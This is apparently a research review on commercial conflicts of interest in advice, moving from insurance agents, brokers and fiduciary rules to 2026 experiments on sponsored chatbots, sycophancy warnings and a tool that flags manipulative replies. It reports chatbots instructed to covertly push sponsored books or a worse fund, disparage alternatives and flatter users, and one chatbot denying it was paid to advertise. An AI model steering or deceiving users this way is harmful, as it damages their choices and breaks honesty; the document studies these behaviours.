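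In another of their experiments, some customers said they had heard that term insurance was good, and others described a need that term insurance would meet. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when a customer stated the belief, and 12 points more likely when a customer stated the need. They went along with mistaken beliefs even when the more suitable product would have paid them more, because contradicting a customer put the sale at risk. Eliminating differences in commission between products would leave this incentive in place, much as setting λ to zero can leave a model sycophantic.

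### A duty to put the client first

American regulators have also tried to change what financial advisers do without banning their commissions. A fiduciary duty makes an adviser liable for failing to put the client's interest first. The commission remains, so r is still positive, but pursuing it at the client's expense becomes risky, which lowers λ if the law works.

In April 2015, the US Department of Labor proposed a fiduciary duty for brokers who advise on retirement accounts. It mattered most for variable annuities, retirement products that insurers sell and whose value depends on underlying investments. Egan, Ge and Tang (2020) found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of these annuities were about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. Sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter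 of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016.

The rule was still a proposal at that point. The department issued the final version in April 2016, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*. Brokers and insurers evidently changed their behaviour in expectation of the rule, and insurers made low-expense annuities relatively more available. A one-year fall can have other causes, but total variable annuity sales fell by only 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion, so sales of expensive products fell disproportionately. Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off, even on conservative assumptions.

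*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares sales of deferred annuities in American states where common law imposes a fiduciary duty on advisers with sales in states where it does not. An earlier draft reported that the duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point and did not reduce the volume of sales.

A duty could produce this result by making bad advice more expensive to give, through the threat of lawsuits, or by raising the fixed cost of being in business and driving some firms out. The published paper finds that both happened. In its simulations, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter. This supports a remedy that works through penalties instead of warnings, although the simulations include duties stricter than any the states had imposed.

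The United States has also used disclosure to help people choose between types of adviser. Because broker-dealers typically charge commissions and investment advisers a percentage of the client's assets, the Securities and Exchange Commission designed a short form to explain the relationship. *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships* (2022) reports tests in which people understood more after reading the form, and about 21% of all participants switched their choice from an investment adviser to a broker-dealer.

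Cost may have been part of the reason, because asset-based fees are generally higher than commissions. But people also moved towards broker-dealers when they learned that both kinds of professional had an incentive to sell products that earned them more. Readers understood the form, which is the usual test of a disclosure, and it moved a fifth of them towards broker-dealers, although the commission had not set out to favour either kind of professional. Whether they would have received better advice is unknown, since the study ended with their choice.

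### The advice gap

The main objection to banning commissions is that savers will have to pay for advice directly and many with little money will go without it, a problem often called the advice gap.

A made-up example shows why small savers are the most exposed to a commission ban. Suppose an adviser spends about the same time on a client with $5,000 to invest as on one with $500,000, and needs $1,000 to cover that time. With a 3% commission, the small saver pays $150 and the large saver pays $15,000, so the large saver subsidises the small one. If a ban leads the adviser to charge everyone $1,000, the fee is 0.2% of the large saver's money but 20% of the small saver's, so the small saver would sensibly decline even good advice.

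Visible fees can also rise by much more than the real price. On Robles-Garcia's figures, a British borrower paid her broker £140 and the lender paid him another £720. If a ban made her pay the full £860, her bill would be about six times as high, although the broker would earn no more. She would be no worse off overall if her lender passed on the £720 it saved, but she would have to pay the broker upfront. Comparing advisers' fees before and after a ban is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether the ban made advice more expensive.

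The UK's Retail Distribution Review banned product providers' commissions on retail investment advice, and the Netherlands and Australia introduced comparable bans for complex financial products. Oxera (2015), an economics consultancy, found that no country had banned commissions on all financial products, and that none had banned them on general insurance for private individuals. Regulators had mostly acted case by case after mis-selling scandals.

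The bans prove that a regulator can stop these payments in a large market, but whether savers gained overall is much harder to establish. A full answer would have to include people who stopped taking advice, people who received better advice, and changes in product prices. Robles-Garcia built a model because she found empirical work on the net effect of such policies very limited. Her simulated loss of 25% is the best number supporting the objection, but it comes mainly from weaker competition between lenders, not from small savers refusing to pay for advice.

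Evidence on fiduciary duty counts against the objection. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that annuity sales did not fall in volume, and *Fiduciary Duty in the Municipal Bonds Market* (2024) found that advisers to American local governments did not raise their fees when they became subject to the duty. But neither result settles the matter, because local governments are not small savers, and advisers with a fiduciary duty can still take commissions and so don't need to bill clients. These studies show that holding advisers to a higher standard need not make advice scarce, but not what happens when advisers lose their main source of income.

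The 19% fall in variable annuity sales could support either side, because some of the missing buyers may have lost advice they needed and others may have avoided a bad product. The harm from losing an adviser depends on what the adviser would have recommended. In India, agents recommended only term insurance in 5% of visits by customers who needed it, and only whole life in 74%. Many of these customers would have done better without an agent, provided they bought some cover.

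That last condition is the best reason not to dismiss the objection. Commissions pay advisers to persuade people as well as inform them, and some people need persuading. Anagol and colleagues quote a 1906 magazine article on American life insurance: "The company that employs no agents does no business." In their experiments, they did not measure how many families had insurance only because an agent had talked them into it.

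The argument is weaker in one respect for AI systems, because much of the advice gap comes from the cost of a professional's time, and one more conversation with an AI system costs far less. A provider still has to cover its costs, but the fee that would replace commissions could be affordable for people a human adviser would turn away.

### Conflicts that returned in another form

Pay rules usually cover a particular payment, and advisers can have the same incentive without it. In August 2009, India's mutual fund regulator banned the entry charges that funds had used to pay brokers. Unit-linked insurance plans, which also invested customers' money in shares, came under a different regulator and kept paying commissions. Advisers could therefore still earn a commission by putting clients' savings into shares through an insurance policy. The disclosure rule of July 2010 closed part of this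 gap, and agents responded by recommending whole life policies.

American mortgage brokers may not earn more from a higher interest rate, but an exception lets them earn a percentage of the amount lent. This is a simple way to pay for a sale. However, it gives brokers a financial interest in larger loans, even when they are advising a borrower on how much she can afford.

Repeat business can also create a conflict. Robles-Garcia found that British brokers preferred mortgages with a shorter initial fixed-rate period. Almost all households refinance when that period ends, and she suggests that brokers may favour short periods because borrowers come back to them for the next loan. A ban on lenders' commissions would not remove this incentive if brokers charged borrowers a fee for each loan. The incentive resembles an AI provider's interest in having users return.

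A ban on payments between companies can also push customers towards companies that sell their own products. In Robles-Garcia's simulation, higher broker fees and a narrower choice of lenders led more households to go straight to a lender. These households avoid a broker paid by several lenders, but a bank's branch favours the bank's own mortgages even without a commission and will never mention a rival's. The Indian agents were already in the same position as the branch, since each sold the policies of a single insurer.

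A ban on sponsorship in AI answers would have the same weakness if the provider also sold flights, loans or insurance. To remove the conflict, a rule would have to cover every way the provider gains from the user's choice, including sales of its own products. Such a rule is much harder to write than a ban on commissions.

The table sets out the main results. The two UK rows are simulations, and the American mortgage disclosure was tested only on hypothetical loans.

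| Market | Remedy | Measured effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mortgages | Disclosure of the broker's premium | Choice of the cheaper loan fell from 85–94% to 60–70% | Bias against brokers' loans that cost the same |
| US mortgages | Ban on pay tied to loan terms | Effect on borrowers' costs not established | Lenders can't cut a loan officer's pay to match a rival |
| UK mortgages | Ban on commissions | Consumer surplus down 25% | Brokers drop 72% of agreements with small lenders |
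| UK mortgages | Cap on commissions | Consumer surplus up at least 10% | Somewhat higher broker fees |
| US teaching hospitals | Limits on sales visits and gifts | Promoted drugs' share down 1.67 points from 19.3% | Possible loss of information about new drugs |
| Indian life insurance | Disclosure of commission on one product | Recommendations of that product down 19 points | Switch to whole life insurance, with undisclosed commissions |
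| US investment advice | Form explaining types of adviser | Better understanding | About 21% switched to broker-dealers |
| US variable annuities | Proposed fiduciary duty | High-expense sales down 52% | Total sales down 19% |
| US deferred annuities | State fiduciary duty | Returns up 0.25 points, with no fall in sales | Higher fixed costs for firms |

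## Whether people discount an AI system's disclosed commercial interest

Disclosure rules for mortgages, drugs and insurance changed what some advisers did, but customers rarely used the information to choose better. People might find it easier to discount advice from an AI system than from a human adviser, because they have no reason to worry about offending an AI. Two large experiments in 2026 tested this. In one, participants chose a book with help from a chatbot that promoted certain titles. In the other, participants chose an investment fund on the advice of a chatbot whose provider gained from their choice.

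### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States and asked each to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500 popular titles. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average, and readers under no influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

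Each reader used one of five versions of the shop. The first was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the second, a chatbot searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's descriptions unchanged. In the third, the researchers told the chatbot to push readers strongly towards the sponsored book without mentioning that it was sponsored. In the fourth, the researchers also told the chatbot to persuade readers, but they warned readers beforehand that it would promote some books and labelled each sponsored book "Sponsored". In the fifth, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers so subtly that they wouldn't notice.

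Afterwards, readers reported whether they had noticed any bias and chose between keeping their book and taking $1. The researchers then explained the experiment, showed them which books were sponsored, and let them choose again.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book over $1 | Kept it after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
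| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade made a very large difference. The pattern was similar for all five models used: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b.

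The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. Without the instruction to persuade, the share was 34.4 points lower, six times the reduction from the warning and labels. Omitting that instruction is separation rather than full elimination, because the chatbot didn't argue for sponsors but the display still listed them first. With no sponsorship, the share would have been about 20% by design, a fall of 41 points.

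The measured effect of the labels could be due to chance (p = 0.47 after correcting for the ten comparisons the researchers made, 0.10 without the correction). The labels may still have an effect that the study was too small to detect reliably. The researchers planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect an effect of around 10 points. They would have needed roughly 1,200 per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 5.7 points.

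The evidence is much clearer that removing the chatbot's instruction worked better than the labels. The 95% interval for the labels runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. For removing the instruction, it runs from a fall of 25.4 points to a fall of 43.3, so the two intervals are 10.2 points apart.

These numbers are less exact than they look, for two reasons. The readers who saw labels took part in a second study, about two weeks after the first ended, so differences between the two groups of recruits may have affected the result. Also, the chatbot that promoted sponsored books only by listing them first wrote no descriptions, while the persuasive chatbots described every book. A fairer comparison would have used a chatbot that described all five books honestly. The result would probably have been similar, though, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so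 honest descriptions would not systematically favor them.

### Why the labels did so little

Judging from the conversations, the labels may have had so little effect partly because the persuasive chatbot criticized the unsponsored books as well as praising the sponsored ones. It attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books more often than to sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points, and wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than an unsponsored one. Of the tactics the researchers measured, these caveats were the most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation.

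If the correlation does reflect cause and effect, a label on the sponsored book doesn't address the bias against the other four. A reader who sees the label may take the praise for that book less seriously, but she has still read discouraging descriptions of the others. To correct for the bias fully, she would also have to think better of the unlabeled books.

The labels did not make the chatbot more aggressive, although disclosure often had that effect on human advisers. The labelled chatbot's instructions mentioned the labels, yet it used almost the same tactics as the unlabelled one. It wrote 64 extra words about sponsored books, compared with 67 for the unlabelled chatbot. The only notable difference was that it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The overall similarity fits the expectation that moral licence would not carry over to AI.

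Readers chose sponsored books less often with the covert chatbot (40.7%) than with the labelled one (55.5%). To avoid suspicion, the covert chatbot had to keep its descriptions similar in length, and it used most of its tactics less. It still steered many people without their knowledge, so the result doesn't justify secrecy. But how hard the chatbot pushed mattered more than whether readers had been warned, so a labelling rule that doesn't limit persuasion fails to address the more important factor.

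About 60% of the readers with labels reported no bias, despite the advance warning. This probably understates how many saw the labels, because some people may not regard openly labelled promotion as "bias". Readers' reactions to the explanation at the end are more informative. If the labels had already given readers the information they needed, the explanation should have changed few minds. But the share who kept their book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the labelled group and 5.2 in the unlabelled group.

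Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. That seems plausible, although the explanation also described the experiment as a study of manipulation, which is a much stronger message than "Sponsored". Even after this explanation, only 23 of the roughly 155 people in the labelled group who had kept their book gave it up for the dollar.

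It is also unclear whether the persuasion hurt anyone. As *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out, the experiment found no significant decline in how often people preferred their book to the dollar. The books were free and came from lists of readers' favourites. A reader who noticed the label and took the sponsored book anyway may have thought it looked as good as the others. To test whether disclosure protects people from bad choices, an experiment must include an option that is definitely worse.

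### A fund that is always worse

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment built around a choice between two funds, one of which is always worse. The experiment ran in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, of whom 2,300 were investors and the rest played banks or advisers.

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. She chose one amount to put into an index fund every period, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase plus 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units per purchase plus 3%.

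Suppose she invests 45 units per period. With provider A, 43 units go into the fund each time, and she keeps 91% of what they grow to. Before any growth, each contribution is therefore worth

(45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.13

With provider B it is worth

(45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.83

The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so provider B leaves her with 3.3% less whether the market rises or falls, which makes B a dominated option for her. If she invested all 100 units, the figures would be 89.18 for A and 91.18 for B, and A would be dominated. The figures are equal if she invests about 66.7 units. Every investor had one right answer, whatever her attitude to risk, but finding it took some work. Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider.

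The other investors had to consult an adviser first. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, which nearly always recommended the sponsored flight in Wu and colleagues' tests. It received the investor's chosen amount and both providers' fees. When asked neutrally which provider was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time, but in the experiment the researchers randomly assigned it a provider to promote.

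Some investors used a chatbot with no stated owner and learned nothing about its assignment. Others used one that the researchers presented as their bank's, and learned that the bank's bonus depended on which provider they chose. The disclosure was true, because another participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider that the chatbot promoted. Human advisers could earn the same bonus, and their investors received an equivalent disclosure. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better provider.

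| Source of advice | Adviser pushed the worse fund | Adviser pushed the better fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 34.4% | 87.2% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Lay adviser, interest disclosed | 48.8% | 80.1% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 38.4% | 82.2% |

When the chatbot pushed the worse fund, disclosure raised the share of good choices by only 0.8 percentage points. The standard error is 4.0 points, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9. Even a rise of 9 points would reverse less than a third of the 29-point drop, relative to no advice, that the chatbot caused without disclosure.

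Changing what the chatbot promoted had a far larger effect. Among investors who knew of the bank's interest, 35.2% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one, and 90.0% did when it promoted the better one, a difference of 54.8 points. Eliminating the conflict would probably produce a similar gain, since the model could nearly always identify the better fund when it wasn't assigned one to promote. The gain could be somewhat smaller because a chatbot with nothing to promote might argue less insistently. Removing the chatbot altogether would have produced a gain of 28.5 points.

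Disclosing the bank's interest didn't seem to change how much investors felt its chatbot's advice influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the advice's influence on their choice at 3.39 on average, whether or not they knew of the interest. Those whom the chatbot had steered towards the worse fund rated their satisfaction with its advice at 3.76, not far below the 3.98 from those steered towards the better one.

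Being good at the task gave investors little protection from bad advice, and telling them about the bank's bonus did not help. Investors who put in at least 67 units were the best placed to check the advice. They tended to be more financially literate, and without advice 87.7% of them chose the better provider, though some may just have looked for the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for them. When the chatbot recommended the worse fund, only 47.9% chose well if it disclosed the bonus, compared with 48.4% if it did not.

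### Conflicted people and conflicted chatbots

Lay advisers had less influence than the bank's chatbot, whether they recommended the better fund or the worse one, although their investors knew about the same kind of bonus. Professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence. When they recommended the worse fund, 38.4% of investors chose the better one, which is not significantly different from the result for the chatbots. Only 200 investors had a professional adviser, so that comparison is imprecise.

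The experiment can't establish whether people are warier of a person with a conflict of interest than of a machine with one, because every human adviser's interest was disclosed and there was no undisclosed group to compare with. The human advisers may have had less influence because they argued less well. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbots averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73, and this difference accounted for much of the gap in influence. GPT-5 mini was in effect rating its own output, but a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

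If an assistant persuades better than a typical human adviser, whatever the reason, its users need to discount its advice more. People discounted the human advisers' advice too little in the coin-jar and house-price experiments, and they appear not to have discounted the bank chatbot's advice at all.

### What the investors did not know

Defenders of disclosure can reply that this disclosure was very poor. Investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which provider triggered it, so they could not tell which way to adjust their choice. If they asked about the bonus, the chatbot was instructed to say it had no information about the exact amount or structure. The researchers tested whether participants understood the savings plan, but not whether they understood that the bank had an interest in their choice, so some may have missed it.

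This reply is stronger than it first appears. An investor who understood the notice perfectly and guessed that the chatbot's assignment was random would learn nothing from its recommendation about which fund is better, so she should ignore it and work out the answer herself. If she did as well as the investors without advice, she would be right 63.7% of the time. The investors who used the bank's chatbot were right 35.2% of the time when it recommended the worse fund and 90.0% when it recommended the better one, which averages 62.6% if the two cases are equally common. Ignoring the recommendation would therefore have gained them only about one percentage point on average.

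So the investors had almost nothing to gain from discounting, and were not necessarily foolish for failing to do it. People outside the experiment have much more reason to be sceptical, because a real bank doesn't choose at random which fund to promote. It usually earns more from the one with higher total fees, which is the worse one for the customer. If its chatbot promoted the worse fund three times out of four, and investors reacted as they did in the experiment, they would choose well only 49% of the time, about 15 points less often than with no advice.

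Investors in the bank treatment learned about the bonus, but they also learned that the chatbot came from their bank, which may have reassured those who trust banks. The two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers also ran the treatments one after another, and the groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region. Adjusting for such differences raises the estimated benefit of disclosure from 0.8 to 3.2 points, which is still well within the range of chance.

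The disclosure in the fund experiment didn't show which option the commercial interest favoured. The book experiment gives some idea of how much that matters, because its labels showed which books the chatbot was promoting, and more than half of readers still chose one. But those readers had little to lose, since, unlike in the fund experiment, no option was clearly worse than the others. Neither experiment tested the kind of notice most likely to work, such as "Your bank earns £2.50 if you choose provider B", on a choice where B might be clearly worse than another option.

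A notice like that could well do better than the vague one, but there is a limit to how much it could achieve by making people ignore the chatbot. About 64% of investors who ignored it and relied on their own judgment would choose well, compared with 90% when the chatbot promoted the better fund. Disclosure would then recover roughly half of what a changed objective could. It would recover more only if investors could infer that the promoted fund was the worse one, which would require the bank's interest to conflict regularly with theirs. The notice would also lead some investors to reject the chatbot's advice when it was right.

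### Labels that people don't see

In both experiments, the researchers put the disclosure where people were likely to read it, but commercial labels are often easier to miss. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Participants used it for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a cover letter, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about advertising.

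One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled ones, and a third saw a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained an advertisement. Clicking on the link opened a panel that listed the advertised products and explained why the user was seeing them. Only a handful of the 58 people in the third group clicked on the link, and 29 neither noticed it nor clicked on it. *Ads That Talk Back*, a later presentation of the study by Tang, Sun and colleagues, gives the share who noticed the link as 51.7%.

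This result applies to one small link, which the researchers modelled on search-engine advertising, and more people would presumably notice a larger label. But the book experiment suggests that making a label more visible is not enough, since its readers had both an advance warning and a label beside each sponsored book.

People were more inclined to raise the advertising with the chatbot. About 18 participants asked about it or told the chatbot to stop, for instance by asking it to remove a passage about Nike. One reported that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Asking the chatbot is a natural reaction to suspicion, so a provider that relies on disclosure would need to make sure the chatbot answers truthfully.

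The labels made people trust the chatbot less, think less well of the products and feel less inclined to adopt its suggestions. People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements, and some mistook the advertising links for references to reliable sources. Tang and colleagues did not give participants a choice between a better and a worse option, so the study doesn't show whether lower trust improved their decisions.

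### When people did discount

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* cites a 2026 study by Farmer and Harding, who report that explicit signals of a profit motive can reduce people's willingness to pay for products that an AI system recommends, relative to products that a human recommends. This is evidence that people sometimes discount advice from an AI system that has a commercial interest.

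Such discounting doesn't necessarily protect people. A shopper who will pay less for anything a commercial assistant recommends is less likely to overpay, but she may also pass up good products. The discount counts as protection only if it is larger when the advice is worse, and a fall in average willingness to pay doesn't show that it is.

The largest reaction to a disclosure came when customers were told that the seller was an AI system. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which this disclosure cut purchase rates by more than 79%. A short notice can therefore change what people do, but customers who reacted to this one were declining to buy from a machine rather than correcting for a bias, since it didn't disclose what the seller stood to gain.

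That experiment also dates from 2019, when few people had talked much with an AI system. By contrast, 36% of the readers in the book experiment used an AI assistant every day, and about half of the investors who used a chatbot did so daily or almost daily. Unease about machines probably protects people much less now.

Warnings unrelated to commerce also tend to change people's opinions of a chatbot more than its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found this for flattery. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics sharply lowered trust in a chatbot's intentions. Lower trust is easy to measure in a questionnaire, but people may trust a chatbot less without making better choices.

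A user who suspects a conflict may do better to change her question than to correct the answer for bias. Maier and colleagues found that a request for a table, about thirty tokens (fragments of text) long, defeated sponsored recommendations in all twelve models they tested. She can ask to see the options side by side without knowing which one is sponsored or how strongly the assistant favours it.

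The tests used models, not human users, so they don't show whether people who see a commercial notice would think to ask for a table. A table also helps only if the user can tell from it which option is better. The investors in the fund experiment could see both providers' fees, and more than a third of those without advice still chose the worse provider.

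## Warnings about flattery and slant, and flags on specific tactics

A user who reads a notice about a sponsor or a bonus learns why an assistant might steer her. A provider can also warn users about the assistant's behaviour, such as a tendency to flatter people or to favour one side of an argument. These warnings can cover conflicts that don't involve a sponsor, including flattery that comes from training on users' approval. Experiments in 2026 tested several versions, from a single line above a chat to an interface that highlighted the manipulative phrase in each reply.

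### A banner above the chat

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, published in June 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested a one-line warning. Their 2,610 participants had each been in a dispute like one of four the researchers described, such as one over leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. Each participant discussed their own dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Cheng and colleagues had used a similar chatbot to show that flattery makes people more certain they were in the right.

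About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third repeated the second and added that this behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

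The first banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table gives the effects of the other two, in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Measure | Banner about flattery | Banner about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
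| Sense of being in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Only the effects in the first four rows are statistically significant, and even those are small. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 43rd percentile.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the banners changed how people saw the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence. The results support this, but they don't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect of interest, and the 95% intervals for people's sense of being in the right include falls of 0.19 under the second banner and 0.20 under the third. The estimated falls of 0.08 and 0.09 are also not much smaller than the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity. The evidence against a benefit is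 stronger for willingness to repair the conflict, where the interval for the third banner excludes any improvement above 0.09.

The experiment can't show how much of the harm remained, because everyone in it talked to the flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues did include a non-flattering chatbot for comparison and found a clear difference.

### A slanted writing assistant

General warnings also failed in a setting without flattery. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked people to write about social and political issues with an AI tool that suggested how to continue their sentences in ways that favoured one side. For instance, a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see suggestions that opposed it. The preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covers two experiments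 with 2,582 people in total.

A survey afterwards found that people's attitudes had moved towards the tool's position. Most had not noticed that the suggestions were slanted or that the tool had influenced them. Some participants received a warning about the bias before they started and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, summed up these attempts as "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

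The tool influenced people more than the same suggestions did when people read them as fixed text. The researchers infer that part of the influence came from people working the slanted views into their own writing. This can't be the full explanation, because attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. But it would make a warning hard to use, because a writer who has just put an argument in her own words may regard it as her own and not discount it for its source, as a reader could.

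### Why a general warning is hard to use

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for the banners' weak effect, none of which their experiment tested directly. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the banners left those feelings unchanged. People may also think that a chatbot flatters other users but not them. And a banner may lead people to think they understand how the chatbot works, which could make them more comfortable relying on it.

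The second explanation seems especially plausible because people are poor at spotting flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo et al., 2025), most novices who solved problems with a sycophantic model could not detect that it was excessively sycophantic. Someone who reads the banner, looks for flattery and finds none may reasonably conclude that her conversation is fine.

Repetition may weaken warnings further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that people can stop noticing a disclaimer that appears on every answer, whatever the topic or risk. They may even take an admission that the system makes mistakes as a sign of honesty. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners lowered trust instead, but their participants had only one conversation each, while a regular user would see the banner hundreds of times.

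A user who believes the warning also has nothing to replace the advice with. As in the number puzzle, she can disregard the chatbot's support, but she still lacks the evidence against her view, which in this case is how the dispute looked to the other person.

### A sycophantic adviser that helped

The benefit of a warning also depends on how much harm there is to prevent. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first inclinations.

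Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how to invest money or how much tax somebody owed. Before each decision, they indicated which way they leaned. They then decided without a chatbot, after chatting with an ordinary one, or after chatting with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted up to four minutes and used either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o.

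The ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap when such people decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of supporting considerations was 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot, which barely narrowed the gap but did not leave people significantly further apart than those who had decided alone.

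Most researchers in a survey by Conlon and Schwardmann did not expect this result. Of the 249 respondents, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, 82% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough neglected points to outweigh its flattery. Someone who leans towards a large gift has probably already thought of the main reasons for one, so the 38% of considerations on the other side are more likely to be new to her. This explanation also fits the opposite result in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, where the chatbot's examples mostly agreed with people's guesses. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot was instructed to take the user's side, which left little room for the other person's. The harm seems to come mainly from what the chatbot leaves out. Consistent with this,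 the share of supporting arguments predicted changes in people's choices better than the amount of flattery did.

A banner that persuaded people to ignore the ordinary chatbot would therefore have made their decisions slightly worse. A useful warning would have to help people keep the new information and discard the slant, which is much harder than lowering their trust in the chatbot.

This finding does not justify leaving sycophancy alone. The benefit shrank as sycophancy rose, so a less sycophantic chatbot might have helped more, although Conlon and Schwardmann did not test one. Most of the decisions they studied were also short exercises with a few dollars at stake, and people probably change their minds about those more easily than about a quarrel with a friend.

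Participants in the experiment also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred flattering replies, but the alternative was a reply that disagreed with them. People may like about as much agreement as current models offer and no more, which would limit how far a company could increase sycophancy before losing users.

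### Flags on individual replies

A much more detailed disclosure did protect people in an experiment by Kynnedy Simone Smith and colleagues, published in October 2026 as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Their interface, DISARM, identified the tactic and the hidden objective behind each manipulative reply.

The 488 participants first rated how true they thought eight statements were, from 0 to 100. The researchers then offered each participant a few topics on which her belief and confidence ratings were both low, and she picked one to ask a chatbot about. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had a hidden, harmful objective related to the topic. If she asked about managing her money, for example, it might nudge her towards high-risk decisions. It could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, and it backed off when she resisted.

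The chat looked ordinary to the 250 people in the control group. The other 238 saw a notice in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and labeled the pressure in the latest reply as emotional, cognitive or social. After a short tutorial, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic, including earlier ones. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, a sentence on how it might be affecting the reader, and the hidden incentive it might serve. Users could also open a summary at any time that counted the tactics and incentives so far.

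After seven to ten messages, people in the control group moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, 78% less. Once the researchers allowed for variation between topics, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups was 7.9 to 16.3 points. The chatbot probably still had some influence on people with DISARM, since chance would not easily explain a movement of 3.3 points.

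DISARM also lowered people's trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, more than four times the largest drop in trust under the banners. It is possible that the banners failed simply because they were weak, and that a warning strong enough to change trust a lot would change influence too. DISARM's effect on beliefs, 0.50 standard deviations, was about 60% of its effect on trust. Under the strongest banner, the change in people's sense of being in the right was also a little over half the change in moral trust (0.09 against 0.16). The similarity may be a coincidence, because the experiments measured different things and the banner estimates are imprecise.

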